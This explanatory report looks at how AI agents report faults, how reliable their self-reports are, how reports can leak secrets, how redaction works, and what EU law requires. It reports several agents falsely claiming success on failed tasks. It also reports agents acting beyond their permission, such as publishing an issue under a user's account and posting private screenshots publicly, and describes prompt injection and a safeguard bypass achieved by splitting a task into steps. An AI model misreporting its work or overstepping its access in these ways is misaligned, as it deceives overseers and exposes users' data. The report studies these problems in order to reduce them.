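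Getting the instruction right was the hard part. When it encouraged reporting too strongly, the agent reported non-events such as having had to think for a moment, and when it was too cautious, the agent retried a broken tool ten times without reporting the problem. Verbeek eventually deleted most of the explicit criteria and gave a few examples of good and bad reports instead.

Some of the faults that agents report would never appear in an error log. Juhl (2026), in *Two things every MCP author should add*, gives a simplified report about Medusa, a system for building online shops. According to Medusa's documentation, programmers could use a pattern to choose which web addresses a check applied to. But the pattern matched nothing, so an access check never ran and let through requests it should have refused. The agent traced the cause and suggested a repair.

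LaunchDarkly, which makes tools for releasing software, says in *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) that about a week of such reports produced more than 100 tickets and fixes that its engineers have since merged.

These companies are writing about their own products and presumably chose good examples. Only Lovable gives a rate for useful reports. None of them counted the faults that their agents met but didn't report, so the accounts show that agents can find real bugs, but not what share of the bugs they find.

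### Whether to believe a model's account of its own failure

A report about a broken tool is easy to check, because an engineer can run the tool. At LaunchDarkly, an agent does this for every proposed fix. It calls the changed tool with real inputs, compares the results with the live system and attaches a screen recording, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

It is harder to rely on a model to report its own failures. Kumar and colleagues ran an agent built on the Qwen 3.7 Plus model on 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. The agent scored above the human reference. It failed 71 tasks, and in 64 of them it claimed success at the end. The other seven ended when the agent ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it. The agent had an option to declare failure but never used it in roughly 9,100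 calls.

In many failed runs, the agent noted the difficulty in its reasoning. In one, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then marked the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. These findings come from one agent on one benchmark, although a much weaker agent did worse, and fewer than half of its claims of completion were true.

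The same Qwen model did much better in a separate step of the same system, which inspected the computer before each task and decided whether the task was possible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. That step asked the model a specific question and had it gather evidence before answering, whereas the later step relied on the model to report problems unprompted at the end of a long task.

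In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much the question matters. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a web page hadn't loaded or a test program had crashed. Each model answered under three sets of instructions, and people judged all 3,600 answers.

| Instructions | Claimed a success that hadn't happened | Invented details | Gave a useful answer |
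|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The plain request for honesty worked well for some models and poorly for others. It cut false claims of success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Most false claims came from tasks in which the user applied pressure. Among the first three models tested, the rate reached 85% when the user forced a choice between answers but was close to zero when the request was neutral.

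That is encouraging for reporting tools, which already use forms and don't usually press the model for a positive answer. But Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tool had worked, so they can't tell whether the form would lead models to report failures that never occurred. The tasks were also artificial and mostly involved a single step. The form changed both the wording and the structure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

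It is harder to get a correct explanation of a mistake from a model than a correct admission of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small navigation test in which researchers asked a model separately about scenes where it had made a wrong move. In all three cases where it had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, but they illustrate a limit on any explanation that a model gives afterwards, because the second answer may draw on information that played no part in the first decision. "I overlooked the wall" could be a sensible guess and still be wrong.

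General questions about a model's habits are worse. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave when they correct themselves. In 96.4% of responses, the models said they openly admit the mistake, even though the instructions asked for typical and not ideal behaviour. In their actual work, they did so 22.9% of the time. A form that asks "Did you handle this correctly?" will probably get similarly flattering answers.

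Researchers have also trained models to call a reporting tool about their own misconduct, as in *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*.

For ordinary bug reports, the evidence favours asking the model narrow questions about observable events. The form should keep the error message separate from the model's theory about it, as Letta's does. Better still, the program can attach the error code and software version itself, so the model can't get them wrong. An engineer can then treat the model's diagnosis as a lead to follow up. Engineers can conclude very little from the absence of a report, because the OSWorld agent rarely reported problems.

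### Floods and duplicates

Agents can write reports much faster than people can read them. One Lovable agent sent 43 messages about a single project within minutes. It had reported a fault, decided the report was mistaken and tried to withdraw it. It had no tool for withdrawing reports, so it used the reporting tool, which sent another message, and then it sent a further message to apologise for that one. Lovable now limits the agent to one report per message from the user.

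A developer that waits for five reports before investigating would have acted on that one confused session. Counting the affected projects or accounts instead avoids this. Duplicates from different users are useful, though, and Sanity fixed `deploy_schema` after similar reports made the pattern clear. Lovable has an agent that removes duplicates, which is sensible if it also counts them.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer defences against bad reports. They usually accept security reports from anyone, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written reports that lack specifics or don't identify a real fault. Some come from autonomous agents that search projects for bugs and submit what they find. Maintainers have to spend time reading bad reports that took almost no effort to send. AgentValet warns its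 users that owners will ignore an agent that files 50 reports a day.

### Private details and planted text

The context that makes a model's report useful also makes it risky. Medusa's sample report explains that the user is building a feature for subscriptions and recurring purchases. Juhl welcomes this because it tells the company what its customers are making. Medusa's documentation search tools also have a field for the reason behind each search, which Medusa instructs the agent to infer from the conversation without asking the user. Medusa also tells the agent not to include secrets or personal information. But a client's unannounced product is neither a password nor a personal detail, so an agent could follow that instruction and still break the freelance programmer's contract.

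Sanity has a similar optional field on every tool, and agents fill it in on 88% of calls. One of the company's examples of a suitable entry is "building a product catalog for launch". Because agents fill it in so often, the field amounts to a continuous, model-written record of what customers are doing, which they may never see. Reports sent through `give_feedback` also include the user's identity when the user has signed in with an account.

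Kentico instructs agents to replace names, credentials and customer data with placeholders, but warns that agents "can and do ignore instructions". Filters that work whether or not the model follows instructions belong in the discussion of what a report may contain.

Text planted by a stranger can make an agent leak private data, as in EchoLeak. Levi's *GitLost* showed this with an agent on GitHub. A reporting tool gives a manipulated agent another way to send data out and a way to submit false reports. Narrative, a data company, runs a feedback server without authentication, so anyone who connects to it can submit reports. Kentico issues keys to its participants, which identify the account behind a report but can't show whether the agent wrote it because of a real fault or because of something planted in a file it had read.

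False reports matter more when a machine acts on them. At LaunchDarkly, one automated agent turns a report into a plan and another can write the code for it, so someone who can influence the report can try to influence changes to the product. As a safeguard, a person approves each change at both LaunchDarkly and Lovable. Verbeek describes looking through automated fixes quickly on a phone before merging them, and wants to automate more of the process. A reviewer in a hurry may well catch a change that breaks something, but a change that works and also does something unwanted is harder to spot.

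### Agents that report in public

An agent can file a report even without a reporting tool. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, a programmer describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent Codex to work overnight on firmware for a small chip. When the agent couldn't find the fault, it used GitHub's command-line program, which was signed in to the programmer's account, to open a public issue with the makers of Wokwi, the simulator he was using. The issue was clear and well organised, with steps to reproduce the fault, logs and file paths. It appeared under his name without his approval, and he had to explain himself when the maintainer replied. The maintainer took it well, and the issue contained no secrets, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agent from publishing them.

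Human approval makes a public report less alarming, but not necessarily more useful. *The Agent Files a Bug Report* (Cael, 2026), written in an agent's voice, describes how the agent opened an issue on Anthropic's public tracker after a human agreed. Claude Code was dropping a tool specified in the agent's configuration. The fault was real, but someone had already reported it in January, and the issue was closed as a duplicate.

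Agents have also published private material while helping with other work. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). Some showed customers' billing records or unreleased features. Programmers had asked their agents to prove that a visual fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents were working from a command line, so some put the screenshots somewhere public instead. In a test, Claude Code created a new public repository for two images from a private project. These screenshots were for code reviews, but an agent that tries to attach one to a bug report faces the same obstacle.

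A private reporting tool may divert some of these reports from public trackers, although nobody appears to have measured this. An agent that still holds the user's GitHub credentials can post publicly anyway. The programmer in the Codex case proposes that agents only draft public issues and a person publish them. He also suggests giving agents their own accounts, as simsong has done. A separate account lets a maintainer see that an agent wrote the issue, but the logs and file paths in it are still public.

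## Limiting what a report contains

A report with nothing private in it does little harm even if an agent posts it publicly. Developers can get closer to that by asking for less information and removing private material from what they still need.

### From a counter to a repository

A report can contain anything from a single number to a client's entire codebase. The table ranks possible contents by how much they usually reveal, using the freelance programmer's failed file search as the example.

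| Contents | Example | What the developer can diagnose | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | "File search failed: 5" | How common a failure is, and whether a new release made it worse | Almost nothing about one user |
| Error code | The tool's name and version, the operating system, the code for a timeout | Which component broke, and under what conditions | The software on the machine; a custom tool's name can identify a client |
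| Structured description | Set fields for what the agent tried, what happened and how it got round the problem | Failures without an error, such as a search that returns the wrong files | Whatever the writer puts in the free-text fields |
| Excerpt | The five search commands and their error messages | Unusual inputs, such as a file name the tool can't handle | File names, a few lines of code, perhaps a password |
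| Transcript | The whole session | Faults that develop over many turns, and instructions hidden in a file the agent read | Everything the agent read, wrote or ran |
| Repository | All the project's files and their change history | Faults that depend on the project's size or layout; an engineer can rerun the task | The client's whole product, colleagues' names, and secrets that someone deleted from the files but not from the history |

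Aggregation and noise, described in a later section, can make counters even safer. The ranking holds only for typical reports, because a three-line excerpt containing a working password can do more damage than the full transcript of work on a public project.

Users can easily underestimate how much more sensitive data a report exposes when it includes a full transcript instead of an excerpt, because the answers they see on screen contain the least of it. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios involving sensitive data. The final answers leaked almost none of it, but the agents passed it to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and it appeared in their logs in more than 60%.

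*Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions that one programmer ran with GitHub's Copilot agent between April and October 2026. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were the programmer's own prompts. The rest were messages the agent wrote and commands it ran, because agents repeat a secret once they have read it. Five access tokens accounted for 208 matches.

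### Asking for more only when a failure is unexplained

Microsoft faced a similar choice with crashes. By 2009 about a billion computers were running the software for Windows Error Reporting, which it had introduced ten years earlier. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009) describe the system in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. It collected data in stages:

1. The computer builds a short label from the name and version of the program, the component that failed and the position of the instruction that crashed. It sends the label and asks whether Microsoft wants anything more.
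2. If so, the computer fetches a list of the data that Microsoft wants.
3. It uploads that data, usually a "minidump", which contains the working memory of the functions that were running, a list of loaded components and a few other small areas of memory.
4. It confirms that it has finished and asks whether a fix exists.

More than 90% of reports contained only the label, because Microsoft already had enough data about that crash. By default, the system tried to collect three memory dumps per label every 30 days. Programmers could request more, such as a full dump of the program's memory or a log file. In one sample of the servers, 1,503 labels had requests for full memory dumps and three had requests for additional files. Of the reports about crashes in the core of Windows, 47% led to a software update.

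Microsoft designed the stages largely to save bandwidth and server capacity, but they also protected privacy. The company could not reliably find personal information in a program's memory, so it collected as little of that memory as it could. The system also blanked out hardware serial numbers before sending anything. Even with these limits, bugs that the system reported were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as bugs that people reported. The comparison is imperfect because people also report things that programmers may not consider worth fixing.

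Under Windows XP, a programmer who wanted a fuller record of a crash had to wait for it to happen again, which it might never do on that computer. Windows Vista instead saved the full record of a system crash on the user's disk, sent Microsoft a small extract, and uploaded the rest only if Microsoft asked. An AI assistant that already keeps its transcripts on the user's disk, as Claude Code does, could do the same.

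The scheme depends on the label, and AI failures seldom have a stable one. A crash occurs at a particular instruction, but an agent's failure, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, develops over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, so no single input and output identify it. Another run may reach the same failure by a different route. Labels were imperfect even for Windows, where 300 million reports produced 25 million different labels. In a test version of Office, up to 37% of PowerPoint's reports may have ended up outside the main group for their bug. Labels based on a model's own description would probably be worse, because two agents can describe the same fault in quite different words.

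Failed tool calls are the easiest AI failures to label. The assistant's software can combine the tool's name, its version and the error code, so the programmer's five failed searches would get the same label as everyone else's. For behavioural failures, the software can sometimes compute a rough label from the sequence of actions. *Soei*'s program looked for cases in which an agent edited code and handed back control without running a check after its last edit. Using rules about which tools and commands count as a check, it flagged 224 of 893 stretches of work. A reviewer inspected 30 of the flagged cases and agreed with 25. A label like "edited code, checked nothing" doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but it helps the developer decide whose permission to ask for an excerpt. Because such labels group failures loosely, the developer would probably need more than three examples of each.

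The label itself can reveal confidential information. Microsoft considered its labels free of customer data and sent them unencrypted. An AI assistant's label might include the name of a connected tool, such as "acme-payroll", which identifies the client. The assistant can avoid this by sending the names of publicly available tools and replacing all others with "custom".

In *Panalyst*, a research system from 2008, the developer's server sent questions about a failure, and the user's computer answered only if the answer revealed no more than the user's privacy settings allowed. A coding assistant could do something similar. For Lovable's file-copying fault, answers to the question "Does the file name contain unusual characters?" would have pointed the engineers to the cause without any user sending a file name.

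### Finding keys by their shape

Sometimes the developer does need text from the session. The most common way to remove secrets from it is pattern matching, which works because many services issue keys in a fixed format. Keys for the email service SendGrid, for example, begin with "SG.", followed by a run of 22 characters and another of 43. A scanner compares each line with a list of such patterns and replaces whatever matches. Many scanners also flag strings that look random but fit no pattern. The replacement text can identify what was removed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that uses volunteers' real coding chats, leaves notes such as "[AWS access key removed by the study]", so a reader can tell a removed key from an empty setting.

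Scanners can miss a key because of the characters around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in different kinds of text. The scanner caught at least 99.76% of them in ten settings but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Several patterns relied on finding a letter or digit next to some other character, and a hyphen doesn't count as a letter or digit. For one common token format, this affects one key in 64. Fixes need testing too, because Mishra's first one looked sensible but made two patterns fail completely on a case they had handled before.

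The kind of text matters even more. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on GitHub issues, which resemble problem reports. The widely used scanners TruffleHog and Gitleaks missed 6% and 10% of the secrets. But when *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed in running web applications, TruffleHog missed 63%, and even the best scanner missed 22%. A miss rate measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and neither study tested agent transcripts. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from an agent's log, in which a command that listed running programs printed a key in the middle of a longer shell expression. A scanner that looks for "api_key=" followed by a value could easily miss that key, and a password that a person made up has no fixed format to look for.

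Pattern scanners also flag a lot of harmless text. Only about half of the strings that TruffleHog and Gitleaks flagged in GitHub issues were real secrets. A language model can filter out these false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model did this almost perfectly on 3,000 strings that patterns had flagged. It could not catch secrets that the patterns had missed, because it was given only the flagged strings.

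Claude Code uses pattern matching to redact transcripts that users agree to share after the satisfaction survey. According to Anthropic, it removes "known API key and token patterns" and uploads source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged. In the freelance programmer's session, that rule would remove a cloud service's access key. It might well leave the database password, and it would certainly leave the customers' names and the client's code. Anthropic says plainly what it uploads, so the programmer can make an informed choice. It describes the same redaction for the local archive that `/feedback` writes for customers of cloud providers. For `/feedback` reports that go straight to Anthropic, the June 2026 documentation mentions no redaction, though that doesn't prove there was none. Some products lack even this basic filter, as tests of the coding agent Grok Build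 showed.

### Twenty secrets

A filter that catches 99% of secrets can still miss one in a transcript that contains many. If a transcript contains 20 secrets and the filter independently catches each with 99% probability, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nearly one such transcript in five would still contain a secret after filtering.

| Chance of catching each secret | Chance that none of 20 escapes |
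|---|---|
| 99.95% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

Gitleaks' 90% on GitHub issues corresponds to the bottom row. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but they come in clusters, because a pattern that fails on one key of a certain format will often fail on all keys of that format. Clustering makes it more likely that a given transcript leaks no secrets, but it doesn't change the total number leaked. If 10,000 users each send a transcript with 20 secrets, a 99% filter lets about 2,000 secrets through.

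A key is more likely to leak when it appears in several places. An agent may copy it into a settings file, a command and an error message, and a scanner that recognises it in two of these places may miss it in the third. Once the scanner has found a key anywhere in the session, the program can remove every exact copy of it.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by listing what to keep instead of what to remove. *Soei*'s logging program stored only approved fields, with no prompts, messages, commands or file contents, and it scrambled the file paths. None of the credential-like strings from the original 45 sessions appeared in its 42,398 stored records. However, an engineer can't read what the agent was doing, so this approach works for counters, error codes and fixed fields but not for excerpts.

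### Detecting personal information

Names, addresses and medical details have no fixed format, so developers use trained detectors to find them. A detector scores each word for how likely it is to belong to a category such as "name" or "phone number". The program treats neighbouring words that score above a threshold as one item and masks it. A lower threshold catches more personal information but also masks more harmless text.

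Numbers with a strict format are the easiest items to detect, but detection tools still differ in how many they miss. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four tools on 1,773 documents that people had checked by hand. Among the documents containing a US social security number, Microsoft's open-source Presidio missed 3%, Google's service 7%, Amazon's 23% and Microsoft's Azure service 30%. The study recorded eleven types of sensitive information, and for seven of them none of the four tools had a detector.

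*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses synthetic records in 25 languages. Its most sensitive group of information includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | Type | Share of the most sensitive items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns plus a general name recogniser | 93% |
| GLiNER | Trained detector | 58% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained detector | 43% |
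| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 23% |

Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", while Claude found 84%. The records are artificial, and the two people who checked a sample of them often disagreed about how sensitive an item was, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking. Language models don't always do better. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), one missed 22% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while the conventional language-processing library spaCy missed only 5% and Presidio found every social security number. Newer trained detectors still miss many items. The best one in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) missed 28% of items in legal text and 32% in medical text, though the test counted an item as found only if the detector got its exact boundaries.

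Tests disagree partly because people differ on what counts as personal. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that public datasets differ on whether to mark the last four digits of a credit card, or a business's phone number. They relabelled 1.12 million examples under a single set of definitions and trained a small detector on them. At the same low rate of false alarms, it found more personal information than larger models in 11 of 14 comparisons. But its twelve categories are all structured identifiers, such as bank account numbers and email addresses, so it would leave the names of the client's customers in the report.

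A developer that accepts free text needs a key scanner as well as a personal-information detector. In *PIIBench* (2026), the general-purpose name recognisers scored zero on passwords, API keys and user names.

### Rewriting the text

Masking too much of a report makes it hard to use. A language model can rewrite the sensitive passages instead. *RedAct* (2026) describes a way for companies to publish records of an agent's work without revealing their know-how. A model first reads the company's private instructions and lists what needs protecting, such as formulas, settings and choices of tool. It then rewrites the agent's messages in more general terms, keeping the goal, the number of turns, the order of steps, the signs of tool use and the final answer. A program rejects the result if its format is invalid or a required part of the final answer is missing. In a problem report, this method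 might change "applied Acme's loyalty discount for dairy wholesalers" to "applied a discount".

A model that redacts a report may change something it should have left alone. An engineer who receives a slightly altered error message may spend a day looking for the wrong fault. In Xia and Park's SlotGuard, a small model on the user's computer can only suggest a passage to hide, giving the line and the exact words. An ordinary program then makes the change, but only if those words appear on that line. The model therefore can't reword anything, though it can still miss a secret.

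SlotGuard also replaces the values it hides with made-up ones of the same form. The file path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` contains no password, but it reveals the user, the client and a planned dismissal. SlotGuard turns it into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. It replaces a key with a random string in the same format.

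Xia and Park tested how well agents could work with redacted text. With the original text, four models completed 93.5% to 100% of 200 tasks. When generic labels replaced paths and keys, every model completed only 2.5%. Labels that gave the type of value raised completion to between 20.5% and 38.5%, but 23.5% of the planted credentials still got through, because some were split up or embedded in other text. SlotGuard, which replaces sensitive values with made-up ones, let no credentials through, and the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. Engineers reading a report also rely on file types, folder structure and the format of connection strings, although they aren't running commands as an agent does. The sessions were synthetic and Xia and Park planted the secrets themselves, so SlotGuard would probably let some secrets through in real use. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which also uses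 made-up substitutes, reports no leaks in 1,124 queries, again from a test set built for the study.

Substitution can hide only what the detector finds. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to detect personal details. The filter missed 37% of them in a small benchmark, so every version of the paper's rewriting missed them too. Realistic substitutes also make the remaining leaks harder to spot, because a reader can't tell a real customer's name from an invented one. The report should therefore mark which values are substitutes.

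### Replacing the input that caused the failure

A developer may not need the user's data at all if it has other data that triggers the same fault. In 2008, Castro, Costa and Martin showed how to produce such data automatically, in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*. Their example is a simple web server that crashes when someone requests an address of more than 20 characters. The request that crashed it contained a customer's name, an embarrassing product and a credit card number, and the standard Windows report included all of them. Their method works as follows:

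1. After the crash, the computer replays the failed run from a log of its inputs and records every instruction.
2. A program goes through the recording and treats each byte of the input as an unknown. Wherever the server's next step depended on the input, the program writes down the condition that the input met. Here the first four characters had to be "GET" and a space, and the next 21 could be anything except a space or a line break.
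3. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, produces a different input that meets them all. Here it is "GET" and a space followed by zeros.
4. The computer sends the new input, which crashes the server in the same way when an engineer tries it.

The method also measures how much the report reveals. If a fraction α of all possible inputs of the same length meets the conditions, the report reveals −log2(α) bits. The four fixed characters, "GET" and a space, contribute 8 bits each. Each of the next 21 characters could have taken 254 of 256 values, which contributes about 0.01 bits each. The total is 32.2 bits, of which 32 come from the fixed characters, which contain no information about the customer.

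Castro and colleagues tried the method on real crashes in five programs. For a Microsoft Word crash caused by a confidential 2.48-megabyte document, the substitute document revealed 0.19% of the original's bits. Word's text-recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original and only "WordDocument", "1Table" and "@" from the substitute. Reports for two web servers revealed 12.2% and 5% of the bits, but these were standard parts of the request and not the user's data. Each report took less than 100 seconds to produce on a laptop. Bits are a crude measure of harm, though, since a single bit can reveal whether someone has an illness. The method can also fail when a program behaves differently each time it runs.

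Because of that last limit, the method can't be applied directly to language models, which often give different answers to the same prompt. But many faults in AI products are in the ordinary software around the model, where the method works well. To report the file-copying fault, Lovable's agent could have created an empty file with a non-breaking space in its name, confirmed that the copy failed, and sent only that. The freelance programmer's assistant could try the failing search on a folder of invented files. For faults in the model's behaviour, the agent would have to run the substitute several times and report how often the fault appeared. An invented project may also be too small or too tidy to trigger the fault. Even then, the attempt is useful because it suggests that the cause is something specific to the client's project.

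### What redaction leaves behind

Removing names from a text doesn't guarantee its author's anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing direct identifiers. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. The interviews still described the research, and a description of an unusual project can be enough to find the paper. The models had safeguards against identifying people, but Li bypassed them by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps.

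Other researchers confirmed this on the same interviews, though the numbers are uncertain. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also identified six scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent named 11, but the interview contradicted the match in two cases. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covered all 1,250 interviews, and its first pass returned 124 confident answers, of which 60 pointed to the dataset and 61 named an individual. The interviews come with no list of true identities, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of those names are right.

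Scientists are easy to identify from a report because they publish descriptions of their work, as many programmers do in public code repositories. A report that mentions an obscure file format, two rarely combined tools and an unusual billing rule may fit only a few companies. Masking names also achieves little when the report includes an account or conversation identifier, as Letta's does.

Confidential business facts are even harder to redact, because their wording doesn't show that they are secret. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of how security teams share information about attacks, describes an analyst who removes the company's internal server addresses from a report before sharing it. The analyst keeps the attacker's address, because other companies need it to check whether they are affected. A detector can recognise both as addresses, but it can't tell whose they are or what company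 policy allows. The review concludes that this decision stays with a person. Developers can make that person's job easier by letting users or operators supply a list of words to remove, such as client names and project codenames, but a list won't catch a sentence like "we're moving all customers to annual contracts in March".

Masking too much can destroy the evidence. If Lovable had replaced every file name with a label, the non-breaking space would have disappeared from the reports and the engineers would have faced the same puzzle. How much masking matters depends on what the developer is trying to find out. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of several cooperating agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with labels hardly affected its accuracy, because the method didn't depend on them. A developer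 should decide what it wants to diagnose before choosing what to mask. If the evidence and the secret are the same string, as with a strange file name, the developer can ask for a description of the string instead.

For serious incidents, neither a heavily masked report nor a complete one is adequate. The records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance, a problem that Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues call the traceability paradox in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts. For instance, a medical agent needs an audit trail, but the trail will contain patients' details. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, each open to different people, and disclosing only the parts that answer an investigator's question. These suggestions are directions for research that the workshop did not test.

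### Redacting on the device or on the server

A program can redact a report on the user's computer before sending it, or the developer can redact it on arrival. Redaction on the user's computer is safer in that the developer never receives what the program removes. The user can also see the redacted report before it is sent. When the developer redacts on its server, unredacted copies may remain in logs or backups.

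The server has more computing power than the device, which matters most for the sensitive details that only large language models find reliably. The device handles simpler items well enough. Presidio, which can run locally, missed fewer social security numbers than the three cloud services. SlotGuard's fixed rules take about 14 microseconds per turn, and its optional local model takes about three-quarters of a second. Hsu and Berlin's detector needs 94% to 97% less graphics memory than the larger models they compared it with. Some server-side redaction also relies on an outside company's detector, so that company receives the unredacted text too.

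Filters are easier to update on a server. If a service changes the format of its keys, the developer can add a pattern for all incoming reports the same day and search the reports it already holds. On users' computers, older versions of the program keep missing the new keys until people update. The two approaches work well together. The program can remove keys and known names before sending a report, and a larger model on the server can look for whatever got through. Kentico follows roughly this order, although its first step relies on the agent obeying instructions rather than on a filter.

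With a cloud model, the company that runs the model has already received the text as inference traffic, so redacting the report doesn't hide it from that company. Redaction does keep a second copy, which is often stored for much longer, from going to different staff. This matters most for customers with zero data retention and those who reach the model through Amazon or Google, because the developer may hold no other copy of the conversation.

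## What the law forbids and requires

A developer may have no right to collect a report even if it is redacted. EU law restricts what a program can send from a user's device, even when the data identifies nobody. Other laws in the EU and some US states require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, sometimes within days.

### Reading data from a user's device

The EU rule that affects telemetry most directly is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie rule. It requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on the user's device or accessing information already there. Consent isn't required for transmitting a communication over a network, or for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. Each EU country writes the rule into its own law, so the details vary.

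The rule covers all information, personal or not, because it protects the device itself as part of the user's private life. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reads it this way in *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2019. The protection extends to companies as well as individuals, and to devices that someone else has supplied, such as a work laptop.

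Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company gains access to a device when it distributes software that later contacts a server on its own, as telemetry does. One company may write the software and another receive the data, as when a program includes an error-tracking service's code. A program that uses information only on the device doesn't trigger the rule, but one that sends out that information, or anything derived from it, does. The EDPB (2024) adopted the final version in October 2024 after a public consultation that changed little.

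A legal commentary published by Mondaq (2023) calls this a "very wide reading" of Article 5(3) that may have unintended consequences. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, defends the rule's breadth as a preventive safeguard, since the rule applies at the moment of access, before anyone has to work out whether the data is personal. But this breadth also means that a count of failed searches needs the same consent as a full transcript, so the rule gives a developer no reason to prefer the smaller report.

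In the freelance programmer's case, the assistant can count the five failed searches on the laptop without asking anyone. Once it sends that count to Anthropic, Article 5(3) applies. The exception for a requested service covers inference traffic but almost certainly not usage metrics, because the assistant works without them. The EDPB's predecessor reasoned the same way in 2012 about software that counts a website's visitors, since people can use the site just as well without it. A developer that provides an off switch for telemetry will find it hard to argue that the telemetry is strictly necessary.

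Article 5(3) is less clear about a developer's later use of prompts it received lawfully, such as searching stored inference traffic for failed tool calls. Whether that use is lawful depends mainly on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

### Consent and legitimate interests

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use information about an identifiable person. For problem reports, the relevant grounds are usually consent and legitimate interests.

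Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove it obtained consent. Article 5(3) uses the same standard. Someone who keeps using a program whose telemetry was already on hasn't, by doing so, consented to the telemetry.

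Consent must also come from the person the data is about. By pressing "send", the programmer may allow Anthropic to read data from the laptop, but can't consent for the client's customers whose names appear in the session. Anthropic needs another legal ground for their data.

Legitimate interests is the most likely legal basis for processing personal data in these reports. The developer must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Repairing a broken file search is a lawful interest. An error code and a few other technical details are usually enough for the repair, in which case sending a transcript with customers' names isn't necessary and fails the test. If only a transcript can explain the fault, the developer must still weigh the interests of customers who have never heard of the assistant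 and wouldn't expect its maker to hold their names. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. This basis alone isn't enough for health data and other sensitive categories, so a transcript from a hospital needs a stronger justification.

A strong interest doesn't remove the need for consent under Article 5(3). A developer that collects error reports from laptops therefore has to satisfy the ePrivacy rule for reading the device and the GDPR for any personal data it receives.

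An employee's agreement is weak evidence of consent. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, warn against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and an employee who fears displeasing an employer can't refuse freely. An employer that wants its staff's sessions to produce reports should find another legal basis and limit the data to what that basis justifies. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive refers to the consent of "the subscriber or user", but doesn't settle whose decision prevails if the employer pays for the service and the employee objects. The safest course for an operator is to turn off optional reporting for everyone, then allow only the reports it can justify without the employee's consent.

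### Proposals to change these rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The German news site Netzpolitik expects Parliament to adopt its own position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing rules apply.

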